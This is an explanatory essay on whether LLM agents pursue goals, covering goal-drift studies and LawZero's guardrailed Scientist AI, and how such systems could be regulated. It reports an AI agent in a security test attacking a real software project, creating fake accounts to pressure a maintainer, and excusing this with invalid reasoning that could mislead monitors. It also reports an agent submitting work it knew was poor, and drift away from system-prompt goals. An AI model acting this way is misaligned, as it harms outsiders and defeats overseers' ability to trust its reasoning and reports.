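Large companies now sell the same idea as a finished product, so customers don't have to install a scaffold, choose a model or know what an agent loop is. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, as Fortune reported that month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through any account the user connects. According to Mark Zuckerberg, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an account with Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month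 and a half, although many may have delegated very little to it.

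## Do these agents pursue goals or only follow prompts?

Success rates on the early benchmarks could not show whether a failed agent lacked the ability or had stopped trying. Success can be just as ambiguous, because a task may be too easy to require persistence.

### Effort and ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate effort from ability. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

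$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of choosing actions at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its skills. A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its skills, so even a weak model can score 1.

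$R_{\text{able}}$ is difficult to find. To estimate it, Everitt and colleagues used toy-block tasks that can be broken down into separate skills. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The model can measure a block any number of times, and averaging 16 measurements cuts the typical error to a quarter. A separate test, in which the model only had to estimate the height of one block, showed how well it could measure when that was its only task. The researchers then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower in which the model made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

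Two blocks picked at random from a set of four make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over random choice, out of the 1.8 cm its measuring skill allows, so its goal-directedness is $1.2/1.8$, or 0.67.

In another task, the model had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A harder version also required building the towers, while a fifth of the actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work. The last task combined all of this with measuring.

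Most of the eight models, tested in early 2025, fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a prescribed tower almost perfectly but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. One of its readings, 11.32 cm, exceeded the height of every block in the experiment.

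The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the length of the record did not explain the shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, but they remained well below what its measuring skill allowed.

A model with a low score may still have a goal. Developers also train models to be brief and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues point out that a model that takes only one measurement may be balancing the goal in its prompt against one from its training. Their ranking is also out of date. They tested models that came before most of the agent training of the past two years, and they had to leave out reasoning models because those kept making up the environment's replies.

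*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier measure that does not account for ability. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe a goal to something if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The score is based on how much better than chance an observer could predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal with some degree of competence. For example, suppose a mouse smells cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its score for the goal of getting the cheese is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell can therefore get the same 0.19 as one that smells it well but wants it less. Everitt and colleagues set out to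 distinguish such cases.

### A key without a door

A model might also appear to pursue a goal when it is only repeating learned moves. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this by changing the agent's surroundings. Their agent, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a goal square on a grid and could see the whole map as text. In the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% in the largest.

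The researchers mirrored the grids, rotated them, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the position of the goal and had not just memorised certain layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent also completed the necessary subgoal of fetching the key, and it reached the goal in every run.

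Then the researchers removed the door but left the key. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress, and that the goal in the prompt did not fully override this association.

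They also looked for the goal inside the network. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the network's internal activity just before the model began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly. It was imprecise about walls, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Another probe, applied after the model had reasoned, predicted the next move with 66% accuracy. Plans for several moves were much harder to read. At best, a probe got the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

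If the agent acts on a blurred map, some of its wrong moves may be right according to that map. On average, 58% of its wrong moves were. This suggests that the agent was trying to reach the goal, but some of the agreement could be chance. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily happen to be right on a slightly inaccurate map. In mazes, where usually only one move is right, the share fell to 37%.

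The network would also be expected to contain the goal's position, because the prompt includes it. To show that the model uses this information, the researchers would have to change it and see the agent head somewhere else. When they overwrote parts of the network's activity, the agent's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, either at the text of the map or just before the answer. So the probes found information that an agent pursuing the goal would need, but the evidence that this particular information steers its behaviour is weak.

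### Does the goal depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no experiment of this kind can measure goal-directedness objectively, mainly because the same behaviour can fit both broad and narrow descriptions of a goal. A mouse running towards cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it would run the same way in each case. A score for "wanting cheese" therefore measures how well the observer's description fits the mouse, and an observer who chose a different description could get a different score.

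They add that the usual models assume a single agent in a passive environment. If two mice race for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. They also doubt that goals have a recognisable form inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but their classifiers did no better than chance.

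That last result has little bearing on the grid experiment. Different networks can do the same job with very different weights, but Arghal and colleagues read the activity of only one network. The argument about descriptions is more serious, and the useless key is a good example. While the door was there, the descriptions "wants to reach the goal" and "wants to reach the goal and likes keys" predicted the same moves.

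But removing the door made the two descriptions predict different moves, and one of them then predicted the agent's moves better, whoever was observing. Experimenters can usually find a test that distinguishes any two descriptions they can think of. They can never rule out every finer description, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of tests will establish exactly what an agent is after, but that doesn't make the choice of description arbitrary. The fairly stable ranking of models in the block tasks also suggests that the scores reflect something about the models, although one team ran all the tests in one toy world.

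Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. That is enough for Bengio's claim. If treating an agent as trying to finish a task lets us correctly predict what it will do when someone puts an obstacle in its way, the people it affects have reason to care, even if its exact goal remains unsettled.

### Emails from unhappy stakeholders

A system that holds to a goal should keep pursuing it after a hundred steps and some discouragement. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to tell the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock suited both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal,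 but no order to switch.

Goal drift is how much the share of the budget invested in the right stocks falls when the agent is under pressure. If that share is 80% when the agent is left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. Each result is an average over 20 runs.

When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted. With emissions as the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. With profit as the goal, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Adding an instruction to pursue only the stated goal and ignore everything else removed most of the drift.

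A few extra sentences in the prompt were enough to make the stronger models keep to the goal, so they had probably not forgotten it. Messages were most effective at drawing models away from the goal when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm, which developers train models to value. A model that lowers its fund's emissions after complaints about pollution may be weighing those values against a loosely worded instruction, as a human manager might, but an observer who knows only the system prompt would record the change as drift.

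In the harder test, the agent had to pursue profit as a temporary means, then return to its real goal of cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues wanted to see whether it would start treating profit as a goal in itself. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. When models did fail, they more often kept their old stocks than bought unsuitable new ones.

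When the researchers replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's replies in that phase with nonsense, the agent drifted more as the amount of nonsense grew, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. This pattern suggests that a model tends to continue its own past behaviour, much as models get more sums wrong when their earlier wrong answers are in the context.

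A follow-up by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used newer models. Except for the older GPT-4o mini, none of them drifted noticeably over 30 steps of pressure. But many of them failed when they had to take over from another agent that had already drifted:

| Test | Kept to the system prompt | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
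| Taking over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash; versions of Gemini and Claude that reason first recovered only partly |
| Taking over after 32 steps of a temporary goal | GPT-5.1 | All others, to varying degrees |
| Developer reverses the goal midway | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning |
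| User asks for the opposite goal | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, in every run | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually obeyed the user |

A model that drifts along with its predecessor seems to hold its goal too weakly, while one that keeps the old goal after the developer has changed it seems to hold it too strongly. Both could happen because the model continues the record of earlier actions in its context. In many of the runs where the model failed after taking over, it correctly identified its goal and bought the right new stocks but kept the old ones.

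Each of these tests had only about ten runs. In a second environment, where agents had to sort emergency room patients by whether they had insurance, most models recovered fully from a bad predecessor. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choice of actions may have helped. The results show that agents got better at holding to a goal between 2024 and late 2025, at least when they start with a clean record. They also suggest a weak point in systems where one agent hands over to another.

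The lapses that METR noticed while comparing scaffolds also bear on whether agents pursue goals. GPT-5 offered to do things for an absent user, such as commit its changes to git. This looks like a habit from chatting, since an agent intent on the result would have done these things or skipped them without offering. Claude Opus 4.5 finished its plan and submitted work that it knew was poor, and METR wondered whether the model has a strong drive to tick items off a list. If so, it was pursuing a goal quite persistently, but the goal was to complete the list rather than the task. In another task, the same model used most of its limited queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers. That was probably a blunder, since it served neither the task nor the list. These are all impressions from individual runs, with no count of how often such lapses happen.

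### Predictors and characters

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models have no real goals. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that having a goal is the essence of intelligence and that predicting the next token does not count as a goal. In his view, a goal has to be about changing the world, and predicting text does not change the text. The training data also show what a person said in a situation, but not what the right thing to say was.

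This is a good description of pretraining. The best reply is that agent training adds what Sutton finds missing. A model that gets a reward when its code passes the tests has learned from the consequences of its actions, through the reinforcement learning that Sutton helped to invent. He could answer that the reward disappears after training, when the agent no longer adjusts its network in response to results. But a chess program still plays to win after its training ends. Sutton's objection is therefore much stronger against the GPT-4 of 2023, inside Auto-GPT, than against the agents of 2026.

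Another view attributes any goals to a character the model plays rather than to the model itself. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that a language model resembles a simulation in which many characters can appear. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar idea in *Nature* in 2023, comparing a chatbot to an actor who improvises a part. The model only predicts what such a character would do next. On this view, Auto-GPT's prompt, which began by assigning a role, introduced a character with goals, and the model continued the text. Inherited drift fits this view well, because a model that takes over from a manager who has abandoned the fund's policy continues to play that manager.

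Shanahan and his co-authors gave the best reply to their own role-play view when they warned that an agent playing someone desperate to survive could do as much harm as a real person in that position, if it has access to email or a bank account. Whether the model wants anything or is only playing a part makes no difference to the people it harms. It does affect how long a goal lasts, because new text in the prompt could replace one character with another, though GPT-5.1's recoveries suggest that training can make one character fairly stable. The role-play view can also explain those recoveries, by saying that GPT-5.1 was playing a more conscientious manager, but it fits both drift and recovery so easily that it doesn't predict much.

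### An attack outside the test

In July 2026, agents in a security test pursued an assigned goal much more forcefully. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5.

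In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet or suggested that they attack outsiders.

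To find out why the model had behaved this way, the institute recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid arguments, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

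These findings are evidence of goal-directedness in the practical sense. The model chose getting code into someone else's project as a subgoal, and when the maintainer stood in the way, it chose another subgoal. It kept pursuing the assigned task throughout, unlike the agents that got distracted or stopped early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the problem as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

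The testers set the task and the model used the attack to complete it, so the incident is not evidence that the model had a goal of its own. Nor does it show a fixed disposition, because Mythos 5 did nothing of the kind in 34 of its 43 runs. An advocate of the character view could say that it was playing a hacker in an exercise where anything is allowed. Its stated belief that the targets were simulated would fit that view, but its answers to direct questions make it less likely that a simple misunderstanding fully explains the attack.

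Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. Someone reading an agent's reasoning during an attack may find a calm explanation of why no real people are involved.

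## Can a question-answering model be kept from becoming an agent?

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, when people could build it as a tool instead.

### Tools, agents and services

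Karnofsky described tool AI and agent AI as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. A tool then displays the result to a person, while an agent executes the action. His example of a tool, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It compares routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can pick another. He saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone. Programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and he expected the same of advanced AI.

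But if the steps are separable, anyone who has the tool can also replace "display" with "execute". A human check between the steps can also miss bad plans. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. Anyone would reject the first, but it is harder to catch a plan whose summary leaves out the drawback that matters.

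The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, which argues that tools will lose to agents in two ways. The first is economic. If a person takes up a share $h$ of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/h$ times faster. A trading program that waits on a human for half of its reaction time can therefore at most double its speed. Branwen also points to chess teams of a human and a program. At first the humans chose most of the moves, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick.

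He also argues that tools will be less intelligent than agents. A system that learns which actions work best can apply the same skill to its own learning, by choosing which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think. He adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to just answer questions, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show how big the gap is, and on many questions it could be zero.

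Eric Drexler took a different position in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected very capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some of the services would develop new services, so the collection could improve itself without any one system having an overall plan. Drexler thought people could get most of the value without general agents, though he didn't claim that nobody would build them.

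The market since 2023 strongly supports Branwen's economic argument. Companies that offered chatbots in 2023 now offer personal agents to millions of people, and experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do. The evidence for his argument about intelligence is weaker, because practice at acting has mainly made models better at acting. Drexler was partly right about demand, since most of the jobs people give to agents are small and bounded. But the same general model does the programming, web search and email, and it is limited mostly by prompts and permissions, which a user can change.

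### An AI that only estimates probabilities

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. They argue that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and that an AI needs all three to escape human control. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the plan as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. They work at LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system.

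The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories $T$ that could explain the data $D$ and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers a question $X$ by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T).$$

Suppose two theories explain a patient's symptoms, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a drug is harmless if the first is true and fatal if the second is. The system puts the risk of death at 20%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would put it at zero.

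The training data are mostly the texts that language models learn from, with labels added. Proofs, measurements and the outputs of programs are labelled as facts. Nearly everything else is labelled as a "communication act", so "the Earth is flat" becomes "someone wrote that the Earth is flat". The system has to explain why the person wrote it, and that the claim is true is only one possible explanation. This is meant to let the system learn from human writing without imitating human aims, such as the wish to survive.

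The Scientist AI's training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after somebody uses it, which LawZero calls consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why with the example of a Brazil footballer who wants to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded for future accuracy would have the same incentive to steer events. The Scientist AI is scored only on how well it accounts for a fixed set of past data.

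### The scaffold around the scientist

These measures address goals that might develop inside the predictor. They don't stop anyone from putting a scaffold around it. Bengio raised this objection to oracles in 2023, and he and his colleagues acknowledge the problem in the 2025 paper. They designed the system to keep no memory between questions, but this doesn't prevent scaffolding, because the scaffold keeps the record.

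Critics of the paper objected that it draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that grades chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes part of a chess-playing agent once somebody plays the moves it grades highest. The best reply is that agents and predictors select their outputs differently. An agent picks outputs for their effects, so it may change them to get around people who try to stop it, while an honest predictor would give the same answer whatever people planned to do with it. This difference holds as long as nobody builds a program that repeatedly queries the predictor and acts on its answers.

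The paper's main technical answer is a guardrail. Before the scaffold releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm $H$ is with and without the release. In the later, more formal version, it compares the two on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} P(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

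If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the chance of harm were 1% without the release, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7.

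The same check can be applied to an agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes to deploy a software patch, and the predictor first estimates the benefits, the harms and its own uncertainty. The guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it.

But the guardrail is part of the scaffold, so whoever controls the scaffold can delete it. Bengio and his co-authors therefore also call for legislation, international treaties and security around the system, and stress that technical measures alone can't deal with misuse.

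### Building the agent on purpose

Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* had already named safe agents as an eventual aim. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, he explained how he would make one from the predictor. The scaffold queries the predictor for the probability that each possible action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then prioritises the actions with the highest probability. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled the criticism that an oracle would be too easy to convert into an agent this way. Bengio agreed that the conversion works like that, and said that the point was to preserve the safety properties.

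Bengio sees the main danger in training the part that chooses actions separately from the guardrail. That part could then learn to propose actions whose harm the guardrail fails to recognise, much as people find prompts that get around a chatbot's safety training. He would use one network for both jobs and train it not to push towards actions where its estimates of harm are unreliable. He said the mathematics behind the predictor would give the agent the same kind of guarantee.

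The underlying paper does not go that far. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a result about the predictor alone and leave agents built on it to future work. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise describes agents as a subject of current research. The theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that raises the risk of the specified harm above a set limit even behind its guardrail:

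$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a billion.

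The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny rests on the number of errors that serious harm would require. The paper takes a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

$$\left(10^{-2}\right)^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

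The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the number is only an illustration. Errors in real networks seem likely to be far from independent, because a single blind spot, such as a tendency to underrate slow psychological harm, could cause most of the 10,000 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues answer that training penalises such a pattern because it departs from the best estimate on many safety questions. However, they haven't shown that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small for any particular scenario, and nobody can calculate either factor directly. Experiments could refute the claim by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

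The paper mentions two further problems that arise with agents. First, steps that each look harmless can add up to a serious risk. Suppose each of 100 actions raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05, which is below the threshold. Together they raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by about 148 and turns a risk of one in 10,000 into one of about 1.5%. A scaffold could limit the total risk for the whole run, but somebody would have to work out how the risks combine. Second, withholding is a safe default for an answer but not always for an action. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may do more harm than one that finishes.

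Wiblin also doubted that the agent would be competent, since earlier models that knew a great deal still struggled to use a web page. Bengio replied that the system could learn without reinforcement learning, from records of what any agent did and what happened next. This may not be enough, because systems trained on the behaviour of others often cope badly with their own mistakes. Under the approach in the 2026 paper, developers can add the results of earlier runs to the data for later training. This could give the agent some practice, but nobody has shown that it would work as well as reinforcement learning.

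Testing it at full scale would be expensive. In the interview, Bengio said a full-scale model would cost billions of dollars and that LawZero had about $35 million in philanthropic funding. LawZero can train small models from scratch or adapt an existing large one, but the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch.

### What a provider can restrict

A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit what customers do with it. Refusing to support tool calls would achieve little, because Auto-GPT and the first version of mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's ordinary text output. The company can do more by monitoring usage, since an agent loop typically sends one long prompt after another, each with the output of the last command, which looks different from most conversations. A determined customer could spread the requests over several accounts, but the company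 can still close the accounts it finds, slow down heavy users, and require approval for payments or deletions in its own products.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it loses all of these controls. Anyone with a copy can run the model in a loop unobserved, or train it further for a few thousand dollars, and the company can't take it back. If a Scientist AI were published, a user could leave out its guardrail. Bengio accepts that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could do this, or tell the system to "fend for yourself". His guarantee is meant to cover harm that the AI would cause of its own accord, not harm that such a person would cause with it.

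### Allowing for what others will add

A developer assessing a model before release has to consider what other people will build around it. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, testers should approximate the most that an attacker could get out of the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should also train the model further.

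In August 2025, before releasing its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold. But the weights remain available, and agent training methods have improved a great deal since then.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary and takes a similar approach for the most capable models. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test a model with the kind of scaffold and tools they expect people to use, and to match the effort of realistic attackers. They also leave a safety margin for improvements after the assessment. If further training or new tools change the model's abilities substantially, they must update their report to the EU's AI Office.

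Neither document can establish how wide the margin should be. A test with a poor scaffold can miss a large part of what a model can do. In programming, at least, good scaffolds now tend to give similar results, and a careful test should capture most of what a hobbyist could add with software alone. The effects of later training are much harder to allow for.

### Rules under each reading of "easy"

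If the claim is only that the loop is easy to build, a ban on scaffolds would be hopeless, because the loop looks like any other short program. Regulators would do better to control what the loop connects to, such as the model, bank accounts and laboratory equipment. They also shouldn't accept a model's lack of goals as proof that it is safe to release.

The stronger claim, that it is easy to get an agent that completes hard tasks, applies to laboratories' customers more than to the laboratories themselves. Few companies have the resources to train a frontier agent, so governments need to require tests and security measures from only those few. Once one of those companies sells access, a customer needs only a simple scaffold to get a capable agent. The rules therefore have to apply before release, and most strictly before a company publishes a model's weights.

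If it is also easy to build a system that holds to a goal, regulators have to plan for agents that resist correction over long periods. If it is hard, that danger is less urgent, but limits on what agents may do without approval are still necessary, because Claude Mythos 5 did not need a lasting goal of its own to attack a real software project.

In his May 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, Bengio suggested banning powerful autonomous systems that act in the world unless they are proven safe. The next month, he wrote in his FAQ that society only needs to limit access to superhuman systems that are not demonstrably safe, and that international organisations should develop the most powerful ones. Such a ban would not have covered Auto-GPT, because the model behind it was not powerful enough. But a short program can turn a powerful model without autonomy into a system that breaks the ban. To be effective,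 the ban would have to restrict access to the model as well, or rely on every customer to obey.

Bengio still wants international agreements, but in the 2026 interview he said that companies and governments resist strict rules because of competition. He expects regulation to become much easier once there is a demonstrably safe way to build competent AI. That would require LawZero to show that both the predictor and the agent are safe, since companies are competing to sell agents.
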